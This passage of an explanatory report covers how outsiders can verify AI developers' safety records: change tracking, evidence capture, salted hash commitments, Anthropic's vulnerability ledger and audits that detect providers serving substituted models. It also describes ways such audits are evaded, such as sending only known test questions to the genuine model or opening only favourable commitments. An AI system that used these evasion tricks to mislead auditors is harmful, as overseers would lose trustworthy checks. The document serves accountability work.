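Open Terms Archive's software downloads documents on a schedule, extracts the relevant text and saves a new version whenever the text has changed. In August 2026 its generative AI collection covered 56 documents from 12 services, in English and as they applied in the European Union. The software runs on a server in Bremen and has checked the documents twice a day since 11 November 2025, a rate of about 41,000 document checks a year.

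The collection mainly covers the rules for using these products, such as terms of service, so it may not include a particular safety framework. The software may also miss a change that a company reverses within a few hours. Tracking fails when a company redesigns its page and the software can no longer find the text, and the project asks volunteers to repair such failures. The software does not distinguish minor edits, such as a corrected comma, from important ones, such as a deleted safeguard.

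The two methods work best together. A monitor could run Open Terms Archive's free software on every developer's safety pages and have an analyst review each change within a day or so.

### Saving a document for a possible dispute

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. A timestamp on the screenshot shows when it existed, not where it came from. Even the encrypted connection to the developer's website doesn't help later. It assures the reader's browser that the page is coming from the right server, but it ordinarily leaves no proof that she could show to someone else. Her best protection is to have other people capture the same document independently:

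1. Log out of any account and note the full address, the time in UTC and the country of the connection, since the server may send different pages to different visitors.
2. Download the original PDF instead of printing the page to a new one. For a web page, save it in the WARC format, which web archives use to store the server's complete response. Take a screenshot as well, to show how it looked.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file and write the digests in a dated note.
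4. Timestamp the note the same day, using both a timestamp authority and OpenTimestamps.
5. Ask two web archives to save the same address, then open their copies to make sure the text is there.
6. Have someone in another organisation, on another network, repeat the first four steps. For a PDF, the two digests should match. For a web page, compare the text.
7. Store the originals where nobody can overwrite them, and do any highlighting on copies.
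8. If the document changes, repeat the whole procedure, send the developer the old and new passages, and publish its reply with both files.

This takes perhaps half an hour for one document, and software can do most of it. If a developer later claims that the reader invented a sentence, the reader can point to copies containing the same sentence that two archives and a stranger obtained from the developer's server.

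The procedure has to start before the change, because nobody can capture the old version afterwards. The checker should also save any blog post or changelog that the document links to, since the developer may have explained the change there.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta" and dated December 2023. The AGORA archive has a copy of that version, so anyone checking it does not have to get it from OpenAI.

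OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as more sharply focused on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself has a list of "key changes" at the back, including some that a critic could easily use against the company, such as OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a risk to manage under the framework.

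Critics found that the list did not mention fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular task. A tester might fine-tune a model on biology to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) quoted him as writing, "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) warned readers that the list was incomplete and that they should not rely on it.

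Comparing the files line by line is not much use here, because OpenAI had rewritten most of the document. It is better to do what the COMPare team did with trial outcomes, and list each old promise before searching for its replacement:

| In the earlier framework | In version 2 | In the list of changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is a tracked risk | OpenAI handles it through other policies | Yes |
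| Nuclear and radiological risk is a tracked risk | It is a subject for further research | Yes |
| Risk levels include "low" and "medium" | Only "High" and "Critical" remain | Yes |
| OpenAI will test fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuning is an example of what to do if OpenAI will release a model's weights | No, according to critics |

The critics were right that the promise had become narrower, but the new text still addresses fine-tuning. It treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that may require fresh assessment. It also calls for testing a version of the model, possibly a separate variant, that almost never refuses dangerous questions. Under a footnote, however, a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

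The framework's section on the reasons for the update gives no reason specific to fine-tuning. The closest is that OpenAI was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. OpenAI called its list "key changes" and did not promise that it was complete. Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework and noted that the update "wasn't strictly required". A reader who relied on the list would have missed the change, but could have found it by searching the new framework and a saved copy of the old one for "fine-tun".

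### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026

Anthropic was much more open about its main change, dropping its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the introduction to version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic states that it has changed its approach and cannot commit to following on its own the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. It attributes this to a collective action problem, since less careful rivals might not pause even if Anthropic did.

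Gallagher reports two further explanations from people at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting otherwise could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will release models based on arguments it finds reasonable.

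An appendix to version 3.0 contains what is left of the promise to pause:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall efforts to reduce risk.
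- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

A checker would therefore record the old commitment as "replaced by conditional promises". Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

The weak point was the change log, where Anthropic promises in the same document to record the differences from the previous version. The entry for version 2.0, in October 2024, has eleven paragraphs with headings. An entry from May 2025 plainly records that Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling the version a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to Anthropic's blog post for a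 summary. Someone who saved only the PDF would have the new rules and the broad reason for them, but not the summary of changes.

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic also promises to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, on its website. For the policy itself, it promises only to keep the current version there, though it has kept the older ones too. Each version has its own file address, so a new one does not overwrite the last.

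Version 3.1 followed on 2 April. Anthropic says in its list of updates that the new version states more clearly that the company can pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, which was already true under version 3.0. A checker should not record this as a return of the old commitment, because Anthropic has not promised to use that freedom.

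## Proving part of a record while keeping the rest private

Archives and change trackers can only preserve text that a developer has published. A developer may have good reason to withhold a text, for example if it describes an unfixed security flaw. The developer can use a commitment, which means publishing a digest of the text immediately and revealing the text later or showing it only to a regulator. Whoever sees the text can use the digest to check that the developer has not changed it since.

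### How a commitment works

Suppose a developer wants to commit to a pass mark for a safety test without revealing it. The pass mark is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the developer chooses 10. If it publishes the SHA-256 digest of "10", which begins 4a44dc15, anyone who knows the range can find the pass mark by hashing each number in turn. The digest of "1" begins 6b86b273, the digest of "2" begins d4735e3a, and the tenth guess matches. A laptop can try all 100 values in well under a second.

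The developer can prevent this with a salt, a random value that it hashes together with the number:

1. The developer's software generates a random 128-bit salt.
2. It joins the label "pass mark", the salt and the number 10, and hashes the result. This digest is the commitment.
3. The developer publishes the label and the commitment, gets an outside timestamp for them, and keeps the salt and the number private.
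4. After the test, it opens the commitment by publishing the salt and the number.
5. A checker joins the label, salt and number in the same way, hashes them and compares the result with the commitment.

In symbols, the commitment is

*c* = H(label + salt + value).

A guesser now has to find the right salt as well as the right number. There are 2^128 possible salts, about 3.4 × 10^38, which makes up to 3.4 × 10^40 combinations. Trying them all at a thousand trillion guesses a second would take roughly a billion billion years. To claim falsely in June that it had chosen 50, the developer would need a salt that gives the already published digest when joined to "50", and nobody knows how to find one.

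Reilly's draft format for AI registers hides sensitive fields this way and requires a new salt for every field. If a developer used the same salt for the pass mark and the test date, opening the date would reveal the salt, and anyone could again find the pass mark within 100 guesses. The format also includes the field's name in the hash so that nobody can open one field's commitment as if it belonged to another. Fixing the salt's length is also sensible, because otherwise a developer might be able to pass off part of the salt as part of the text.

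### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, through Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it found were still unpatched, so the team could not safely describe them. The team acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify.

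In an appendix to the same post, Anthropic listed the SHA-3 hashes of 15 reports and working attacks. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. The list gives no reporting dates, so it doesn't show when each document is due. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

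Anthropic opened a much larger ledger on 22 May, and it had 7,349 entries as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). By then, the company had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 findings that the maintainers had patched.

Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a JSON file about one finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of this sealed record:

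- the finding's identifier, title, project and type of bug;
- the version of the code and the location of the bug in it;
- the times when Anthropic discovered the bug and created the record;
- the severity that Claude and an outside security firm each gave it;
- a description, technical details and steps for reproducing the bug;
- the SHA-256 digest of a file that demonstrates the flaw.

Anthropic enters "null" for anything it did not know, or chose not to commit to, when it computed the hash. Once Anthropic opens an entry, a checker can download the JSON file, hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

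| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, and the sealed record |
| Withdrawn or marked as a duplicate before opening | Only the hash and commitment date, with the new status |
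| Withdrawn after opening | Normally everything, with the date of withdrawal and any recorded reason |

The window follows a convention that Anthropic describes as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, learns that the bug was already known, or edits the record, since an edit produces a new hash and therefore a new entry. A duplicate is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and the other entry carries the details. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it cancels a reveal after publication, it takes down the report and the sealed record and keeps only the hash and identifiers. Three of its totals fell between October and November, which Anthropic attributed to finding many duplicates and no longer counting them or some withdrawn findings.

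Anthropic hashes each record as a whole, so it cannot prove a record's severity rating without revealing the rest of the record. This means no one can check the ratings it shows in the second stage until the third.

The sealed record also has no salt. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) shows an opened entry for a flaw in c-blosc2, a data compression library. Six of its 15 fields are null, and the only substantial text is a title and a one-sentence description. Someone who guessed the wording would still need the creation time to the second and the last eight characters of the identifier. If Anthropic chooses those characters at random, they have about a trillion possible values and work rather like a short salt. This is probably enough to stop casual guessing, but Anthropic includes the identifier in its reports to maintainers, and a proper 128-bit salt would be easy to add.

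### What the commitment dates prove

The "Date committed" column comes from Anthropic's own records. According to the dashboard, the date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that the hash existed by the time someone outside the company saw it.

Anthropic gives 9 April as the commitment date for the c-blosc2 entry, but the ledger did not open until 22 May. The maintainers had released a patch on 27 March, eight weeks before outsiders could see the hash in the ledger, so in principle someone could have written the record after reading the patch. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and Trail of Bits, the security firm that reported the flaw to the maintainers, judged it real and highly severe. But the evidence that Anthropic found the flaw first comes from Trail of Bits and the maintainers, and the hash does not strengthen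 it.

When the ledger opened in May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would let people prove that a finding existed and when it was committed. That wording survives in a copy on another website. On the November page, Anthropic claims only that readers can check later details against the hashes, which is more accurate. According to another early text, a fragment of Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* on a news aggregator, Anthropic publishes the hash immediately after an outside firm validates the finding. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports that the ledger received only two bulk updates in its first few months. He also found that the ledger's reveal dates did not match the days on which Anthropic opened the entries.

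Copies saved by outsiders can provide better evidence of when a record existed. On 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries and that Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings. He noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard meant reported to maintainers, which a casual reader could easily mistake for made public. His message is dated evidence of the counts, but not of the hashes. Someone who had saved and timestamped the full list that day could now show that every hash in it existed by 23 May, without relying on Anthropic's records.

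Copies can also reveal changes inside the ledger. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* linked a flaw in the publishing software Ghost to the finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed the same flaw under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Because the identifier is part of the sealed record, the two entries must have different hashes. The explanation may well be innocent, such as a duplicate that Anthropic merged, but a reader with only the November list of advisories would not know that the flaw had been linked to another identifier.

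The dashboard also shows a checksum of the machine-readable data behind it, which Anthropic republishes with each dated snapshot. If that data includes the full list of hashes, a reader could date all 7,349 entries by timestamping the checksum. Anthropic could largely resolve the complaint about dates by doing this every day, but its description of the checksum does not mention an outside timestamp.

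### Evidence that the findings are real

A hash cannot show that a bug exists, so readers have to look for evidence in outside firms' reviews, maintainers' responses and patches. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent) of those reviewed. The confirmed findings include bugs that others had already reported or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic prioritises severe findings, so the rate may not hold for unreviewed candidates.

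Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63 per cent) directly to maintainers without this check, and warns that they may contain false positives. In May it said on its dashboard that maintainers had requested the direct reports, but the November text lists such requests as only one of the reasons. Carlini and colleagues had promised that Anthropic would announce any change to its human review in advance, so a checker could reasonably ask when the company announced this change.

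Maintainers, who know their own software best, agree with Claude's severity ratings less often than the firms do. The firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88 per cent of the 1,868 findings in Anthropic's comparison. Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and Claude cannot see. Garrity also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

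Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a slow one. A patch shows that a maintainer found something worth changing, but Anthropic's report did not always prompt the change. Garrity found 18 opened entries whose patches predated the report.

Before the ledger existed, critics had little to examine. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and did not know how often the model raised false alarms. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that the model's 244-page system card lacked a count of unknown vulnerabilities, a list of public catalogue numbers (CVEs) and a false-positive rate. At first Garrity could connect only one CVE directly to Glasswing, according to daily.dev, and he asked Anthropic for a dedicated page of advisories.

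The dashboard now provides that page. In November it showed totals of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub security advisories, many of which readers can look up on sites that Anthropic does not control. It also gives the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed. It does not give a false-alarm rate for Claude's unfiltered output, because nobody has reviewed most of the candidates. It also falls short of the independent auditing that Schneier and Lie wanted, because Anthropic hired the firms and compiles the totals.

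Those totals have not always matched. When Garrity checked them after the summer update, the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Some of the gap could come from findings that maintainers had patched but Anthropic could not yet open. But that would not explain why the dashboard's separate CVE list had 70 entries when the main ledger contained 82.

### Redacting three paragraphs out of forty

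The same method can make a redacted safety framework checkable. An ordinary digest does not work here, because blacking out a paragraph changes the file and therefore its digest. A reader with the redacted PDF and a regulator with the complete one would have two unrelated digests, and neither could use them to show that the files came from the same document.

Suppose a framework has 40 paragraphs, and the developer wants to withhold numbers 12, 13 and 31. It gives each paragraph its own salt and computes

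*c*₁₂ = H("12 of 40" + salt₁₂ + text of paragraph 12),

and likewise for the others. It then builds a Merkle tree over the 40 commitments, signs the root and has it timestamped. The public version contains:

```
37 paragraphs      text and salt of each
12, 13 and 31      commitment only, with the reason for withholding it
whole document     root, signature and timestamp
```

A reader hashes the 37 published paragraphs with their labels and salts, puts the three published commitments in the positions of the withheld paragraphs, and recomputes the root. If the result matches the signed root, the 37 paragraphs are unchanged since the date of the timestamp, and the developer has withheld three paragraphs at the marked positions. The reader learns nothing about what those three paragraphs say. She also can't tell how long they are, because a digest has the same length for a sentence as for a page.

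A regulator who receives the full text also needs the three missing salts. The regulator hashes paragraphs 12, 13 and 31 with their salts and compares the results with the published commitments. If someone softened paragraph 12 before handing it over, its digest will not match. If all three digests match and the other 37 paragraphs are the same as the published ones, the regulator has the document that the developer redacted. The regulator can then judge whether the developer's stated reason for redacting a paragraph fits its content, which is the part of California's redaction rule that the public cannot check.

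The salts are essential here too. Paragraph 31 might read "We will add safeguards if the model completes more than 20 per cent of the tests". Without a salt, anyone who had seen a similar sentence in an earlier version could find the figure by trying every percentage from 1 to 100. But if the developer loses a salt, the regulator can no longer confirm that paragraph, so the developer should store the salts with the unredacted text, and a regulator should treat a missing salt as a failed check.

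The developer still decides where each paragraph begins and ends. It could put an embarrassing admission in the same paragraph as a sensitive technical detail and withhold both. A regulator would notice this, but the public would not. Committing to each sentence separately would allow narrower redactions, but the developer would have to keep more salts and would reveal more about the structure of the hidden text.

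There seems to be no public example of an AI developer redacting a safety framework or system card this way. Anthropic's ledger uses commitments but opens each record all at once. Reilly's draft comes closer because it commits to every field separately. To open a few fields for one recipient, an organisation signs and sends a package containing the recipient's name, the values, their salts and the digests that link them to the root. Reilly expects this to make leaks traceable, but a careful leaker could probably avoid being traced by passing on the value, salt and digests without the signed package. Those items are the same for every recipient, and anyone can check them against the public root.

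The number and timing of sealed entries also reveal information. Reilly notes that a sudden run of suspensions in a register could reveal an incident before the organisation reports it, so he suggests adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule. This conflicts a little with the need for precise dates. Daily batches would be a fair compromise, but with batches every three months, outsiders could date an entry only to within three months.

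### Sealing many versions and opening one

A commitment proves that the developer fixed one answer in advance, but the developer may have fixed other answers as well. Suppose a higher score on a test means a more dangerous model, and the developer seals 100 possible limits, one for each number from 1 to 100, and lists the hashes without labels. If the model scores 35, the developer can open the commitment to 36 and announce that the model stayed below a limit set months ago. The hash would be correct and the timestamp genuine. The developer could also appear to have predicted the results of ten pass-or-fail tests by sealing all 1,024 possible combinations and opening the one that matched.

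Readers can catch this by counting the commitments. The developer should number them and publish a label with each one, such as "pass mark for the June network-attack test". It would then have to explain a second entry under the same label, and 100 such entries would make the trick obvious. Readers may miss some commitments if the developer spreads them over several websites, so they should accept only those in one agreed public log.

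Each commitment also needs an opening date, which the developer sets when it publishes the hash. Otherwise the developer can say indefinitely that the 99 inconvenient entries are still confidential. Anthropic's ledger is weaker here because the date depends on patches and extensions. In June, Garrity counted ten unopened findings that had passed the 90-day mark, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. He also pointed out that under Anthropic's policy, details were due after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but another part of the policy generally called for a 45-day wait after a patch. The policy also allowed a 14-day extension and further exceptions in extenuating circumstances. Giving a maintainer more time can be justified, but a checker needs to see the new date and the reason for it.

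A developer can also hide a wrong answer by withdrawing the entry. After the summer update, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, or about 9 per cent, which was more than the 202 marked as fixed. He took this as a reason to doubt the high rate of confirmed findings Anthropic claimed. Some withdrawn entries may be edited records that Anthropic relisted under a new hash, and some may be false alarms. The public cannot tell which, because an entry that Anthropic withdraws before opening it stays sealed and shows no reason. Anthropic could publish a short reason for each withdrawal, such as "edited, replaced by entry 4,210" or "not a real bug", without helping attackers. It could also open withdrawn records once they are harmless.

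These rules matter more for a pass mark than for a software bug. Anyone can list 100 possible pass marks and be sure that one will fit, but it is much harder to invent a report of an unknown flaw that a maintainer later confirms. But a model that generates tens of thousands of candidate bugs can find some real ones among many false ones. A developer that sealed every candidate and opened only the real bugs would make the model look far more accurate than it was. Preregistered evaluations need the same protections.

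### Deleting personal data

An append-only log can conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. An incident report might name an injured user or the employee who made a mistake. If the developer puts the name in the log, it cannot remove the name later without breaking the log's proofs. If it instead logs an unsalted hash of an employee's name, anyone with a list of the company's 500 employees can find the match in at most 500 guesses, as long as a copy of the log exists.

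Reilly's solution is to put only a salted commitment in the log and keep the value and salt elsewhere. To erase the value, the organisation destroys all copies of both, including backups. It then adds a log entry giving the record, field, time and legal basis, but not the name of the person who asked for the erasure. The old commitment stays in the tree, so every proof still works, but nobody without the salt can recover the value or confirm a guess.

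The erasure does not remove copies that other people already hold, such as an auditor's file. Reilly also warns that a value from a short list can still be guessed afterwards. With a proper salt, only someone who kept the salt can do this, but outsiders cannot confirm that the organisation destroyed its copy of the salt. He says no jurisdiction he knows of has settled whether leaving the commitment in place satisfies a legal duty to erase.

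Erasing the salt also destroys evidence, because a checker can then never establish what the field contained. A developer could therefore use privacy as an excuse to get rid of an awkward admission. The checker can still question the recorded reason for the erasure, and can still check the rest of the report if the developer committed to each field separately. Keeping names out of the log altogether is better. Reilly forbids even a commitment to a person's identity, because anyone who obtained the salt could confirm a suspected name. Under his rules, an incident record describes the type and scale of harm, which is usually all an outside reader needs.

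## Showing which model a record describes

Even if a developer signs, logs and publishes a system card in full, the card can describe a different system from the one customers use. Since testing the model, the developer may have retrained it, compressed it to save money or given it new instructions, all under the same product name. Aguirre and Millet (2024) note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a malicious provider could have an auditor certify one model and then deploy another, and users would have no way to tell. Ordinary updates probably cause far more mismatches than fraud does, but a reader cannot detect either kind from the card.

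### What makes up a deployed system

The weights are only one of the parts that determine an answer:

| Part | What a developer might change | Does the digest of the weight files change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the model further on new examples | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Round each weight from 16 bits to 8 | Yes, if it saves the rounded weights; no, if the software rounds them while loading |
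| Sampling settings | Raise the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common | No |
| System prompt | Tell the model to decline medical questions | No |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run code | No |
| Safety filters | Loosen the software that blocks dangerous questions | No |
| Routing | Send easy questions to a smaller model | No, but some users reach a different model |

Evaluators often switch off the safety filters to find out what an attacker who got past them could do. Their results then describe a more dangerous system than the public one, which is fine as long as the developer explains this in the system card. Routing between models is harder to document. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, software chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question, so two people using "GPT-5" could have been using different models.

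### Signing model files

Anyone can download an open-weight model and hash it. A large model comes as a folder of files, including the weights, settings and rules for splitting text into pieces. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s Model Signing standard covers such folders. The developer's software hashes every file, lists the names and digests, and signs the list. The reader's software repeats the hashing and checks the signature. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a modern computer can probably hash in a few minutes.

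The developer can sign the list with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that spares it from having to guard a key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account, receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes, and signs the list. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Readers then check the account name instead of a key, but they still need a reliable source for which account the developer uses.

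A match proves that the reader has exactly the files that the account holder signed, so the check can catch damaged downloads and tampered copies on other websites. A match does not prove that anyone ran the tests in the system card on those files. The developer can explicitly claim that the tests were run on them by putting the model's digest in the card and signing the card too. On Hugging Face, the card is a file in the same folder as the weights, so one signature can cover both, but the developer then has to sign again after even a small correction to the card.

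A signature also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Aguirre and Millet demonstrated a partial remedy, AICert, in which a security chip records a training run's code and data together with the digest of the resulting weights. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's cloud and with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it.

### When the digest and the behaviour disagree

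Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of a model and gives the saved files new digests, but the model's answers may hardly change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several models with compressed versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. They also trained software to tell the original models' writing from that of the compressed ones, but it did no better than chance. Compression had a larger effect on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, whose score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4 per cent to 15.2.

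A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Hashes of the weights taken before and after that change would have been identical.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on commercial services, using an audit that flags a service if its answers look unlike those of the model it advertises. One service openly added its own system prompt to the Qwen3.8-27B model, and the audit flagged it 79 per cent of the time on short answers and 99 per cent on long ones. Eight other services ran models compressed to about four bits per weight, and the audit flagged each of them at most 1.3 per cent of the time on short answers. On long answers, it flagged some of the compressed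 Gemma models far more often, though several of those services also ignored the customer's temperature setting.

After comparing digests, a checker still has to find out whether any mismatch matters or, if the digests match, ask for the system prompt.

### Comparing the answers of two services

Most customers use the leading models through an API, an interface that receives questions from their software and returns answers. They never receive the weights, so they can't hash them. They can still send the same questions to two endpoints, the addresses where software sends its questions, and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. This takes more than one answer from each endpoint, because the wording of a model's reply normally varies each time.

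Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this. It compares two answers position by position and counts the matches. Given a pile of answers from endpoint A and another from endpoint B, the distance between them is

average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B.

Suppose each answer is one word. A replies "red" 70 per cent of the time and "blue" 30 per cent, while B replies with each half the time. Two answers from A match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.50 for two answers from B, and also for one answer from each. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If A and B behaved identically, it would be zero on average.

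With a limited number of answers, the distance will rarely be exactly zero, even between identical endpoints. The auditor can therefore pool the two sets of answers, split them again at random and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the recomputed ones, the endpoints probably differ.

In their main trials, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and collected an average of ten continuations of each. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as compression and watermarking, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

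They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the companies, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

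These results apply only to what the companies sold in 2024. A flag did not prove that a company had swapped the model, since the company could instead have compressed the weights or made a mistake in its software. Cai and colleagues later switched off all randomness and sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, and the answers never matched exactly.

### Providers that substitute only some answers

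A provider can save money with less risk of detection by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues simulated this with an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

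Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. But many providers do not release them, and a provider that thinks it is under suspicion can stop releasing them.

The audit by Mei and colleagues needs only the text of the answers, plus a copy of the advertised model's weights. For each answer, the auditor runs the advertised model and computes

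*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ typical variation in surprise,

where surprise measures how unlikely the model considers the words. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, and then counts the answers with *z* above 3. In one setup, an honest service could have up to seven such answers in 200, and the auditor would flag it at eight.

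In simulated audits of 200 requests where another model wrote a tenth of the answers, this method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It wrongly flagged services that had made no substitution at most 6.9 per cent of the time. The test by Gao and colleagues and a newer one, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the substitutions. That comparison may favour the method by Mei and colleagues, because it covered only short answers and used their own adaptations of the rival tests.

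The worst result came when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The audit of long answers caught it at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This result is the most relevant to system cards, because a checker who suspects that a developer has quietly made a small update is looking for a difference of about this size.

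Some unofficial resellers seem to make larger substitutions. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini through undocumented routes, and 187 research papers that had used them. They tested three of the services closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's style of answering with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support but not prove a claim about which model is running, and that it does not show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Even so, a safety researcher who used one of these services may have published results about the wrong model.

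Newer methods are designed to give auditors more detail than a yes-or-no answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one meant to estimate how much of its traffic a provider serves with a substitute model, and how many questions an auditor would need to ask to find out.

### The missing reference for closed models

All these tests need a trustworthy sample to compare against. For Llama, that sample comes from Meta's published weights, but for a closed model it has to come from an endpoint. The tests in *KBF* (2026), for example, take each model's reference fingerprint from a chosen provider on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. This can expose a reseller that serves a different model from the one it claims, but the developer's own endpoint is no use as a reference when the checker doubts the developer itself.

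An outside evaluator with early access could fill this gap by saving the model's answers to several hundred private questions before release. After release, the evaluator would ask the public service the same questions from an ordinary account and compare the answers. The developer could not easily single out these questions if they looked like normal traffic. The evaluator would have to use the same system prompt and settings both times, or at least know how they differed. Anyone else could run a weaker version of this check by saving answers on release day, which would reveal later changes but not whether the release-day model was the one the card describes.

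### Remote attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Remote attestation replaces this guesswork with a signed statement from hardware about the software a server is running. Apple built it into Private Cloud Compute, the system it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. In broad outline, it works like this:

1. Apple publishes the software image for each version it runs on its servers, and enters the image's measurement, which is a digest, in an append-only public log.
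2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. It combines each digest with the previous ones, so that software loaded later can't erase the record of what came before.
3. The hardware signs the resulting measurements with a key that the server's software cannot read or copy.
4. The user's iPhone checks the signature and confirms that the measurements belong to software in the public log.
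5. If they do, the iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it. If not, it sends nothing.
6. Researchers can download the same image, check it against the log and look for flaws.

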